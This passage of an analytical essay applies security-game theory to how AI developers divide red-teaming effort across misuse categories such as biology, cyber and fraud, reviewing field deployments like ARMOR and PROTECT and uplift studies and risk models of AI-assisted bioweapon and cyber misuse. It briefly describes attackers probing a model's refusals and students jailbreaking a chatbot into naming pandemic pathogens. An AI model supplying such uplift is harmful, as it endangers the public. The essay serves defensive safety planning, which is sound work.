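Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found the same pattern in a more general model. The best policy against chance is to concentrate resources on the sites where they have the most impact, while the best policy against a strategist is to spread them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing resources proportionally. In the table, proportional division does worse than the equalised division in both columns, so a developer can't defend it as a compromise between the two kinds of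 risk.

Many real defenders face both kinds at once. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, analyses this case separately, using the example of a health service that has to prepare for both bioterrorism and natural disease outbreaks. An AI developer is in a similar position. Its model can give a careless user dangerous advice about chemicals, and someone else can deliberately use it to make a weapon. Some of the same staff will have to work on both problems.

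Defenders can go wrong if they estimate how often each kind of attack happens and then treat the estimates as accident rates. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that this can happen even when the experts' estimates are good. Suppose an attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from a success to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts them to 200,000. Plan B looks better for the attacker, so a defender who treated the estimates as accident rates would protect heavily against B.

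But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that the attacker finds it would and uses it, and a 40% chance that the attacker falls back on A. Defending only against B now saves 540,000 lives on average, and protecting against both saves 576,000. The plans are the same as before, but what the attacker has learned changes the probability of each attack and the best defence. People who misuse AI models can often do this kind of research very easily, by typing a prompt and seeing whether the model refuses.

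Records of past attacks can also mislead a developer about where to put its effort. In the three-category example, suppose attackers can't see the developer's division and both sides settle into a Nash equilibrium. The attacker then chooses cyber 71% of the time and biology 29%. Both attacks are worth the same to the attacker, and this is the only mix that gives the developer no reason to move coverage between them. A developer that counted incidents might conclude that it should move effort from biology to cyber. That would be a mistake, because the division was already the best available and an attacker who noticed the change would choose biology.

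### Why fraud gets nothing

Leaving a target undefended can be the right decision. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) proved this for a defender who isn't sure what the attacker wants. In a plain-language version with the same title, Bier (2005) explains that this is most likely to be right when the budget is tight and the targets differ widely in value. Her example is US counterterrorism grants, which Congress distributed by a formula that guaranteed each state 0.75% of the money. Wyoming got more per person than New York. An attacker who cares about damage is unlikely to choose Wyoming, so in the model much of that money does no good.

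In the three-category example, the developer would start to cover fraud only if its total coverage exceeded 1.65, the amount needed to reduce the expected loss to 10 in each of biology and cyber.

This result depends on there being a single attacker who makes one attack, finds all three categories equally easy, and wants to cause as much harm as possible. Hardly any fraudsters fit that description, since most are after money, so it would be a bad mistake to stop testing for fraud on the basis of this result.

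Suppose instead that each category has its own attackers, who never switch, and that over a year there is one biological attempt, one cyber attempt and 50 attempts at fraud. Full coverage would save 100 in biology, 40 in cyber and 500 in fraud, so the best division now puts all the effort into fraud. The loss from each attack is the same as before, but the answer has reversed because attackers no longer switch categories and there are many more attempts at fraud.

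The result also depends heavily on the figure of 10 for the loss from fraud. If word got round that a model would help with any scam, and that loss tripled to 30, fraud would be the attacker's best option under the equalised division and would need some coverage. It is more sensible to read the zero as a reason to spend the next hour of testing elsewhere for as long as fraud stays this much less harmful. It has no bearing on whether to remove the fraud safeguards that a developer already has.

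In Bier's model, a target can also be too secure. When the attacker's preferences differ from the defender's, strengthening one target may deflect attacks to another where they do more damage. The defender can be better off leaving the first target a little weaker, even if further protection is free. This can't happen in the zero-sum example, because the attacker already goes wherever the damage is greatest. It could happen to an AI developer if very strong cyber safeguards led even a few capable attackers to turn to biology. That seems unlikely for most cybercriminals, since the skills are so different, and a developer would need good evidence of such switching before holding back on a safeguard.

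### What the answer depends on

The developer has to know the payoffs, and the division of effort can be very sensitive to them. If the loss from a biological attack were 1,000 instead of 100, biology's coverage would rise to 0.96 and cyber's would fall from 0.29 to 0.04. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the harm of an epidemic, so whether cyber gets a serious testing programme or almost none could depend on whose estimate the developer uses.

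The attacker's payoffs are even harder to know, because they may include publicity, the difficulty of the attack and other things the defender doesn't understand. Bier treats them as uncertain, which gives the defender a reason to hedge. As she says, nobody would advise the United States to spend its whole security budget on smallpox, no matter how terrible an attack would be, because terrorists may have no access to the virus or may fear infecting their own communities.

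The model assumes that effort works like coverage. In the example, the developer can take a tenth of its effort away from cyber and get exactly a tenth more protection in biology. A guard can move between doors in this way, but specialist testers mostly can't move between harm categories. *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) relaxes this assumption by letting each resource have a different effect at each site, which is closer to a red team with several kinds of specialist. A deeper difficulty is that a guard stops a burglar directly, while a tester only finds weaknesses that someone else has to repair before any attack is stopped.

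The targets have to be independent, so that protecting one does nothing for the others. Jailbreak resistance often violates this condition, as GPT-6 Astra's improvement in biology, cyber and violence together suggests. Powell treats shared protection as a separate case, giving border defence and intelligence as examples. A developer that only compares categories with one another would overlook this option. Suppose the developer in the illustration moves a fifth of its coverage effort into training that makes the model harder to jailbreak in general. Before counting the training's effect, the best division of the remaining 0.8 leaves a worst loss of 34.3. The training is worth it if it stops more than one in six of the attacks that would otherwise get through, since that brings the worst loss below the 28.6 expected without it.

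The attacker is assumed to be rational in the narrow sense of always picking the option with the highest expected payoff. Under proportional division, an attack on biology is worth 33.3 to the attacker and an attack on cyber is worth 29.3, so the attacker always chooses biology. Real people make mistakes and have habits. Models such as quantal response allow for this by making the attacker more likely, but not certain, to choose the better option.

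Finally, the attacker in the basic game observes the coverages, but nobody outside a developer can look up the probability that its safeguards will stop a cyberattack. This matters less in the zero-sum example than in most games, because the best division is the same whether or not the attacker observes the coverages. That no longer holds if attackers have mistaken beliefs about where the safeguards are weak.

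### A proposal to use these games for AI evaluation

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Stackelberg security games to decide where AI evaluators should spend their time. One of its four authors, Milind Tambe, worked on the systems for airport police and air marshals. The paper also suggests using the games to check training data for sabotage and to decide which AI model should handle which task, but evaluation is the use most relevant to red teaming.

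Kim and colleagues treat the organisation that audits the model as the defender. The targets are domains such as coding, medicine and law, and the limited resources are reviewers, who may be human experts, weaker language models or teams of AI agents. The payoffs reflect how much harm a failure would do in each domain. Errors in coding, for instance, might be frequent but fairly minor, while errors in medicine might be rarer and much more serious. The auditor solves the game to decide how to assign the reviewers, who then use red teaming and jailbreaking to test their own domains. Kim and colleagues expect the audit plans to be partly random, and think an auditor could keep updating them after the model's release.

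The attacker is the least settled part of the mapping. Kim and colleagues say the attacker can represent either someone who exploits lightly monitored domains or uncertainty about where the model will fail. These call for different divisions of effort, since ordinary mistakes don't shift to another domain when the auditor moves its reviewers. Treating such mistakes as an attacker's work is cautious, but it can raise the average loss. In the table above, the equalised division loses an average of 22.4 to accidents, when 16.7 was possible. The game therefore fits deliberate misuse better than ordinary errors, and an auditor who faces both would need something more like Powell's mixed case.

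Kim and colleagues acknowledge the difficulties. An auditor would have to set payoffs that reflect the risk of rare disasters rather than average error rates, and update them as models and attackers change. Human reviewers, weaker models and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and there is no agreed way to represent them all as resources in one game. Many tasks combine several steps or tools, so it is unclear what should count as a single target. There is also little data on how attackers behave, mostly jailbreak logs and red-teaming records.

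These problems are serious, and most of them restate the assumptions of the basic game. The paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and offers no experiment. It doesn't work out an allocation for a real model or compare one with what an experienced red-team manager would have chosen. Evidence on whether these games help defenders has to come from places where guards and patrol boats have followed the schedules.

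## Security games in the field: airports, flights, ports and wildlife

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport started using a security game to schedule road checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs. Similar systems followed for air marshals, airport security staff, the Coast Guard, transit police and wildlife rangers. Milind Tambe's research group helped build all six systems, and its members and their clients wrote most of the evaluations.

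The evidence for these systems varies widely in quality. Simulation is the weakest, because researchers test a schedule against the same assumptions about attackers that they used to create it. Expert judgement is better because it draws on knowledge from outside the model. Counts of seized guns or drugs describe real events, but they also depend on many things besides the schedule. Comparing patrols before and after a change can show what defenders did differently, but not how attackers responded. Controlled field trials provide the best evidence, but only the transit police and the rangers have run anything close to one.

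### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

The airport police had to decide when and where to set up vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and which of the eight terminals their dog teams should patrol. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) describes the old checkpoint routine. The police ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day, and rotated through the locations in a fixed order, so anyone who watched long enough could have predicted the next location.

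ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes) replaced this routine with a random schedule that favoured the more important targets. Airport security experts supplied the payoffs in long consultations with the researchers. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the payoffs ultimately depended on how many people an attack might kill, and that the researchers had detailed data on passenger numbers in each part of the airport at different times of day. The police could override the schedule but in practice did not.

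In a simulation by Taylor and colleagues, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six teams that chose terminals with equal probability. This is limited evidence for ARMOR, because the researchers scored both schedules with ARMOR's own payoffs, against attackers who behaved as ARMOR assumes. A schedule that treats busy and quiet terminals alike is also easy to beat.

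Another test multiplied all the defender's losses from successful attacks by four, and the best schedule hardly changed. This is only mildly reassuring, because the losses stayed in proportion to each other, and experts are more likely to disagree about how much worse one attack would be than another. In the earlier example with biology and cyber, changing one loss relative to the other moved most of cyber's coverage to biology.

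The researchers also paid volunteers to play a game in which they tried to steal treasure from pirates, who guarded it according to different schedules. ARMOR's schedules did better than uniformly random ones in every condition tested, including when the players couldn't observe the defence. These attackers were real people, though volunteers for a computer game may not plan the way terrorists do.

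The record at the airport is harder to interpret. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms, and one of them found 22 guns. Perrault and colleagues say that gun and drug seizures rose significantly after ARMOR arrived. But the airport's security budget had also risen, and the police now ran several checkpoints instead of one. More checkpoints would probably find more guns under almost any schedule. The seizures are also weak evidence about terrorism, because most people who drive to an airport with a gun are not planning to attack it.

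A senior airport police officer told Congress that the airport had become safer and gave ARMOR some of the credit. A group of Israeli transport security specialists judged it a key part of the airport's defences. Taylor and colleagues accept that such reviews can't quantify the benefit, but they think experts would probably notice an obvious flaw. Security professionals give this kind of evidence more weight than computer scientists do. When the US aviation regulator compared seven ways of evaluating airport security over several years, the best method was to average the opinions of experts. The police also kept using ARMOR for ten years, which suggests that they found it useful.

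### IRIS and GUARDS

The Federal Air Marshal Service began using IRIS (Intelligent Randomization in Scheduling) in 2009 to assign armed air marshals to flights. According to Shieh and colleagues, a flight's value depends on factors such as the number of passengers, the cities and countries it connects, and any special events. Each marshal's flights must also form a round trip, with each flight leaving from the city where the last one landed and enough time to board.

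This makes the game much harder to solve. Eight years after IRIS went into use, *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues, 2017) still listed air marshal scheduling among the problems that existing methods couldn't solve satisfactorily at the size required. The paper's approximation ran up to 1,000 times faster, with a loss of about 5% in solution quality.

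IRIS also had a stronger predecessor than ARMOR did. Teamcore (2008), the news page of Tambe's group, quoted a statement from the air marshals that their strategy already relied on intelligence, risk and an element of randomness. IRIS therefore had less room to improve on existing practice than a system that replaced a fixed rota. Perrault and colleagues report that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for US airport security, evaluated IRIS and found it useful, but they give no figures from that review.

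The TSA was also the client for GUARDS (Game-theoretic Unpredictable and Randomly Deployed Security). Airports can carry out hundreds of security activities besides passenger screening, but they don't have the time or staff to do them all. GUARDS chose among them at random, taking account of the threats each one addressed. This is probably the closest of the six to a red team's problem, because the resources differ so much in what they can do. Korzhyk and colleagues say that the TSA was testing GUARDS for possible use at more than 400 airports. Neither they nor Shieh and colleagues report any field results.

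### PROTECT in Boston

The Coast Guard oversees 361 US ports, according to its *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012). It can't keep a boat beside every important site in even one of them. In April 2011, its Boston station began scheduling patrols with PROTECT (Port Resilience Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism). Shieh and colleagues, a group of researchers and Coast Guard staff, published an unusually full account of the deployment.

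PROTECT divides up patrol boats' time. In the first design, the software sent a boat from one target to the next. This would have required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets, and it seemed like micromanaging the crews. The researchers and the Coast Guard therefore grouped nearby targets into nine patrol areas, since a crew can often watch several targets at once. Each patrol starts and ends at the base and must finish within a time limit. The schedule gives a start time, the areas to visit, and what the crew should do in each.

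The crew can do a shorter or longer activity in each area. A longer one is more likely to catch an attacker but leaves less time for other areas. Coverage therefore depends on how often the crew visits a target and how well it protects it. This is more realistic than assuming that a guard stops every attack at one door, and it would also suit a developer choosing between a quick check of one harm category and a thorough test of another.

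A contracted risk-analysis firm set the payoffs by giving each target in the port a value based on factors such as economic damage, injuries and deaths. In the researchers' tests on the Boston data, the defender's payoffs ranged from −10 to 5. The researchers treated the game as zero-sum "as a first step", which meant assuming that attackers gain exactly what the Coast Guard loses. They used quantal response to allow for attackers who make mistakes, and PROTECT appears to have been the first deployed security system to do so.

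Outsiders can't easily check values like these. *GUARD* (2025) introduced a set of test problems for game-solving software because researchers rarely have access to real target values. Many use random numbers instead, but *GUARD* found that a defender in a randomly generated security game can often get close to the best possible result with very few resources. Such games make poor tests because they lack much of the difficulty of protecting a real port. Outsiders would face the same problem with an AI developer that kept its payoffs secret.

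The clearest evidence for PROTECT is its effect on patrols. Before the station adopted it, patrols peaked on the fifth day of the week and were scarce on the second. Defense Media Network reports that analysts at Purdue University, who helped develop the system, had also found in the historical data that high-value areas got more visits on some days than on others, although their value hadn't changed. After the station adopted PROTECT, the gap on the second day disappeared and high-value areas got consistently more visits through the week. The U.S. Coast Guard also says the old patterns were eliminated. The comparison is good evidence that patrols became harder to predict and visited high-value areas more often, though it isn't exact because the Coast Guard had redrawn the patrol areas in the meantime.

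Staff questioned whether the new schedules were really random. One user noticed that the same area kept coming up. It did so because its payoff was about ten times that of the rarely visited areas. Staff also asked why no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days. The software was working correctly, since 60 random start times will miss about two of the 24 hours on average if all hours are equally likely. The researchers prepared a layman's briefing on probability and concluded that users would lose confidence in a model if nobody could answer questions like these.

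The Coast Guard also set up a team of mock attackers, the Adversarial Perspective Team, whose members tried to think like people with ties to al-Qaeda. They considered such attackers' goals, skills, resources and possible attacks, then judged how strongly the patrols would deter them before and after PROTECT. They found that deterrence had increased.

This is the most direct evidence about deterrence in Boston, but it isn't very strong. Shieh and colleagues don't say how large the increase was, and the team was partly judging its own work. Its advice had helped shape PROTECT, including the decision to stop assuming a perfectly rational attacker. The team also gave boat crews better guidance on how to carry out patrols, which may explain some of the improvement it saw.

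The same problem affects the crews' reports. There were no documented reports of illicit activity in the port before PROTECT, and crews made some afterwards, with no extra boats or money. The increase may partly reflect better record-keeping. Companies in the port said that "the Coast Guard seems to be everywhere, all the time", which at least suggests that the patrols had become more visible.

A developer could use mock attackers more rigorously by letting an independent team attack any harm category it liked, both before and after changing how it divides its effort. The developer would record which categories the team chose and how often it succeeded. The team would still be guessing what real attackers want, but the developer would have actual results to compare.

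### Field trials with fare evaders and poachers

Fare evasion does much less harm than terrorism, but it happens so often that researchers can test a schedule on it. TRUSTS was a system for scheduling fare inspections on Los Angeles trains. Its first version failed because officers couldn't keep to the timetable. When a train ran late or someone needed medical help, the rest of the day's plan no longer worked. Perrault and colleagues describe how the researchers rebuilt the model to allow for interruptions.

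They then tested the new version against the transit police's usual approach over 21 days in 2013. The game-based patrols recorded significantly more captures, warnings and violations. This is probably the best evidence that one of these systems can beat existing practice, because the comparison took place in the field and didn't depend on the model's own payoffs.

However, catching more evaders does not necessarily reduce evasion, and the three-week trial gave regular passengers little time to learn where the inspectors were. A simpler method that sent officers to the places with the most evasion might have done just as well in that time, then become less effective as passengers learned where to expect them.

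PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) plans patrols for park rangers, who usually each have a very large area to cover. At one point, Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda had only 60 rangers for almost 4,000 square kilometres, or about 65 square kilometres each. The researchers used patrol records and features such as animal density and slope to estimate what poachers want, instead of asking experts. The software predicts the threat in each square kilometre and then plans routes that take the terrain into account.

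In a small first field test, rangers in another Ugandan park, Queen Elizabeth, went to two areas that the model had identified as hotspots but that few patrols had visited. They found three sets of snares in a month, a better result than in 91% of past months. Snares may have built up because so few patrols had gone there, so it is hard to know how much of the result to credit to the model.

A second test lasted eight months and covered 27 areas, some with a high predicted threat and others with a low one. Rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in the high-threat areas as in the low-threat ones. This is much better evidence, because the low-threat areas provide a comparison and the difference is large. But it supports the predictions more than it supports the game. Even when rangers know where the snares are, they have to decide how to divide their patrols once poachers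 start to avoid them. The test also didn't measure whether poaching fell.

### Why deterrence is hard to measure

Measuring deterrence directly would require counting the attacks that didn't happen because of the security, which Taylor and colleagues say generally can't be done. An airport could in principle switch the system on and off on different days and compare the results, but they consider that impractical and possibly unethical.

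The problem is worse when attacks are rare. Suppose an airport would suffer one attack every 20 years on average, and a new schedule cuts that to one every 40 years. The chance of no attack in the first decade is 61% without the schedule and 78% with it. A decade without an attack is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely if the schedule halves the attack rate as if it does nothing.

Counting seizures doesn't solve the problem, because better checkpoints can raise or lower the count. They catch a larger share of the people who carry guns, but if word gets round, fewer people will bring guns. A fall in seizures could therefore mean that deterrence is working or that the police are looking in the wrong places. Taylor and colleagues suggested comparing the number of suspects stopped at checkpoints with the number stopped by other methods, but the airport considered those statistics too sensitive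 to release.

They contrast physical security with fraud detection, where cases are frequent, companies have a lot of data, and investigators can often work out afterwards which cases they missed. A company can also run several detection methods on the same live data. An AI developer has both kinds of problem. It could probably run a useful trial on attempts at fraud or routine hacking, but it may never see enough serious biological attempts to learn much from counting them. Good results in fraud would be some evidence that the method works, but they wouldn't show that people who want to build biological weapons respond in the same way.

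### The claim of $100 million in savings

Kim and colleagues, arguing for the use of security games in AI safety, say the games have saved the US government more than $100 million. They cite two economic evaluations from 2020, but the claim needs some qualification.

*Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2020) valued ten research products that Coast Guard staff had selected. Their combined median net benefit was about $385 million, but the inputs were so uncertain that the range ran from $54 million to $877 million. Most of the ten weren't security games. *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)* (Maya, 2019) breaks the total down by product. The largest item was a model for predicting coastal floods, at $256 million. The two security games, PROTECT and ARMOR, accounted for $35.5 million and $29.0 million, or $64.5 million together.

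Maya credits ARMOR with benefits of about $3.2 million a year. Roughly $3.0 million of that depends on the assumption that ARMOR cut the number of teams needed from four to two, and the rest comes from extra drug and gun seizures. But Taylor and colleagues found that the police ran more checkpoints after ARMOR arrived, because their budget had gone up. So the $3.0 million is probably best understood as what it would have cost to get the same protection from the old routine, not as money the airport stopped spending.

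The second evaluation, *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (2020), estimates large net benefits for both airport patrols and air marshals. A later summary of 25 evaluations, by von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022) in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, estimates IRIS's median net benefit at $529.8 million. Adding PROTECT and ARMOR brings the total to about $594 million, well over $100 million. IRIS accounts for nearly nine-tenths of that total, and the other two games together fall below $100 million.

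"Saved" is also a misleading word for these sums. PROTECT's $35.5 million benefit, for instance, is the estimated value of making the port less vulnerable at the same cost, not money that any agency recovered.

The evaluators also had a stake in the results. Most worked at CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California that says it developed ARMOR (CREATE, 2025). The Department of Homeland Security funded both the centre and the evaluations. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues say that the evaluations got favourable peer reviews. Among the difficulties, they list estimating how an agency performed before it had the new tool, which they call both challenging and indispensable. They also report that benefits exceeded costs in all 25 cases. The agencies had picked promising projects, which helps explain this result but also makes the figures a poor guide to what a new user should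 expect.

### When a good schedule serves a doubtful programme

Even if IRIS schedules air marshals very well, the marshals may not be worth their cost. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, put that cost at $1.2 billion a year, including about $250 million for the seats airlines must give up. They then asked how many attacks there would have to be for the programme to break even.

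Stewart and Mueller considered a hijacking like those of September 11, 2001, in which terrorists fly an airliner into a building and cause a loss of $50 billion. They estimated that measures other than air marshals, including passenger screening, locked cockpit doors, and passengers who would now fight back, would foil about 93% of such attempts. They assumed that a marshal would be on a targeted flight 10% of the time and would almost always stop the hijackers. Marshals make a difference only when everything else has failed, so they raise the total to just under 94%.

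If marshals reduce the risk by one percentage point, they are worth 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, per attempt. It would take 2.4 attempts a year to cover the $1.2 billion. These are attempts that would succeed if there were no security, but the other measures would stop most of them even without marshals. The one-point reduction is rounded up from an estimate of 0.6 points, at which the programme would need four attempts a year.

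| Reduction in risk from marshals | Loss of $10 billion | Loss of $50 billion | Loss of $100 billion | Loss of $200 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 percentage point | 12 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 percentage points | 6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

*Attempts per year needed for air marshals to break even, from Stewart and Mueller's estimates.*

Better scheduling helps, but not enough to justify the programme's cost. If intelligence and a good schedule put a marshal on 25% of the targeted flights, risk would fall by about 1.7 percentage points. Assuming a successful attack causes a loss of $50 billion, the programme would still break even only if there were more than one attempt a year, and far fewer have been observed.

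Many of these inputs are guesses. Stewart and Mueller assume that the layers of security are independent, which they admit may be wrong, and marshals could deter some people from attempting a hijacking. But most of the estimates for the other layers are cautious, and if those layers are stronger than estimated, marshals add even less. The case against spending $1.2 billion a year on marshals seems fairly strong, unless their deterrent effect is much larger than estimated.

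This is hard to reconcile with a benefit of $529.8 million from IRIS. If there were one attempt every ten years, the one-point estimate would make the entire air marshal programme worth $50 million a year, or $500 million over a decade, which is less than the value given to its scheduling software. The discrepancy may arise because the IRIS evaluation relies on what it calls "the rationality assumption". If that means assuming that the government already buys a sensible amount of security, a better schedule is worth what it would have cost to get the same improvement by hiring more marshals. That could easily be hundreds of millions of dollars, even if the improvement is worth less than that to passengers.

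Stewart and Mueller instead proposed cutting the air marshals' funding by 75%, doubling the budget for training and arming pilots, and fitting every airliner with a second barrier that protects the cockpit when its door is open. They estimated the barriers would cost $13.5 million a year. With the other two changes in place, keeping the air marshals at full strength would cost another $900 million a year and reduce the risk by only 0.1 percentage points.

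IRIS couldn't have produced any of these recommendations, because it only assigns the available marshals to flights. An AI developer that used a security game to divide its testing hours among harm categories would likewise need a separate analysis to find out whether some of those hours would do more good if used for engineering.

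## Estimating the harm and the likelihood of misuse in each category

In the airport and port security games, people who knew the sites supplied the required payoffs. An AI developer has a harder time estimating them because the attacks that worry it most have rarely or never happened. It has to rely on experiments, expert opinion and its own traffic, and the resulting estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

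### What a payoff should measure

A developer's safeguards can only prevent the harm that its model adds over other tools. Estimating that harm starts with severity, the harm that a successful attack would do. Suppose an attack would kill 1,000 people, and an attacker succeeds 2% of the time with a search engine and textbooks and 3% of the time with the model. The expected deaths per attempt are 20 without the model and 30 with it, so the model adds 10. A developer that used 1,000 or even 30 as its payoff would overstate what perfect safeguards could achieve. If the attacker wouldn't have tried without the model, though, all 30 deaths count.

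The attacker's gain must be estimated separately from the harm, and it depends on what other tools are available. If a ransomware gang could earn 90% as much using a rival company's model, good safeguards on this one would reduce its income by only about 10%. A group that wants to kill people has no profits to estimate, so analysts have to infer its aims from what it says and does. PROTECT's designers avoided this problem by treating the game as zero-sum, which means assuming that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. A developer could reasonably make the same assumption for biological misuse, but not for fraud.

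Along with payoffs, a red team needs a rough estimate of how likely anyone is to attempt the attack. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, propose collecting the evidence in three stages. The first, plausibility, is whether an AI system can do the harmful task even once, which red teaming usually tests. The second, performance, is how well, reliably and cheaply it does the task compared with the alternatives. The third, observed use, is who actually misuses the system, for what, and how often.

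In an exercise at MIT, students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. Policymakers took notice, but nobody had checked whether the students could have done as well with Google. The exercise showed that this kind of misuse is plausible, but not how much harm the chatbot would add. Most red-team results are evidence of this kind, so a developer can't estimate the payoffs in a security game from its jailbreak reports alone.

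Each stage has a weakness. If testers fail to get a dangerous answer, a better prompt might still produce one. Performance in a laboratory may not carry over to a criminal working at home. Observed use is the most direct evidence, but it leaves out the people who don't get caught, who may be quite different from those who do. Analysts' guesses about who will misuse a technology also have a poor record. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s US officials feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

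### Experiments with novices

The best way to measure what a model adds is an uplift study. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to work through the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025, with the safety classifiers turned off.

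Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The AI group did get further. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

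A developer can turn a ratio like this into the share of successes that the model adds. If people succeed r times as often with the model, the share is 1 − 1/r. Even after a large and careful trial, that share could be anywhere from zero to 62%, with a central estimate of 30%.

Tests on a computer gave a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. By the same formula, the model's share would be 76%. The gap may be partly because laboratory work needs practical skill. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube the most helpful resource. The AI models also often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents for one of the core tasks. A developer that set its biology payoff from computer tests alone would probably set it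 too high.

The trial is already out of date, though. It ended in August 2025, and the results came out six months later. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 between July and November 2026, all much more capable than the models the novices used. A developer should treat the trial as evidence about how far computer tests can mislead, not as an estimate of how much a current model would help a novice.

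### Asking experts

Asking experts is much faster than running a trial. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends the IDEA procedure (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again, and the organisers combine the second-round estimates. Asking for the extremes is meant to reduce overconfidence.

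Hong and colleagues' trial gave a rare chance to check such estimates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions but no special knowledge of viruses, did best, with a median of 16%. This is one noisy comparison, but it is a reason not to rely only on specialists.

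The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. After they learned the trial's results, the median fell only to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, the median rose to 0.7%. Much of the uncertainty evidently comes from things that laboratory trials don't measure, such as how many people want to start an epidemic.

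Forecasts also depend on the AI capabilities that forecasters are asked to assume. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical milestones, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

### Risk models

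A risk model breaks the estimate into parts, so that experts can at least see where they disagree. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does this for epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. He multiplies six things:

- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share who would get past the police and other defences
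- the share of those able to do it who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack starts an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti considers AI that lets an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps with planning. He estimates that, without further safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic from such a virus would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90% range for the 14,000 figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Eleven reviewers gave a lower median estimate of 8,000.

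The least reliable estimate is probably the share of people who would attempt an attack. Righetti puts it at three in ten million a year for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology. Nobody can check a figure that small, yet doubling it doubles the deaths expected from that group. Other models have the same problem. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) scores each attempt by multiplying the chances of success at each step of an AI model's instructions by the expected casualties. To get a total, it estimates the number of attempts from the 30 mass murders recorded in 2017. Mass murderers may be the closest group with good records, but few of them have shown any interest in biology.

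Cyberattacks are much more common, so there is more data on them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Nine experts estimated how AI would change these numbers for ransomware attacks on smaller companies. An AI model playing five different experts supplied the estimates for all nine kinds of attack.

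On ransomware, the human and simulated experts' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, which the simulated experts sometimes put 70% lower. Their estimates of how much AI raised the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. This matters because a developer needs to know the number of attackers and the damage they do to compare categories.

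In two of the scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk. One reason was that the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those for attacks without AI, which excluded the rare, very expensive attacks and lowered the average. A developer could mistake this effect for a real reduction in risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they think publishing them is useful because other experts can point to the specific numbers they dispute.

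A risk model can be more useful for finding which capabilities would change the payoffs most. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts and forecasters to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits. Their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. If a developer's tests suggest that its next model could give attackers this ability, the developer has a reason to raise the payoff it assigns to cyber misuse before any such worm appears.

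### What production data can measure

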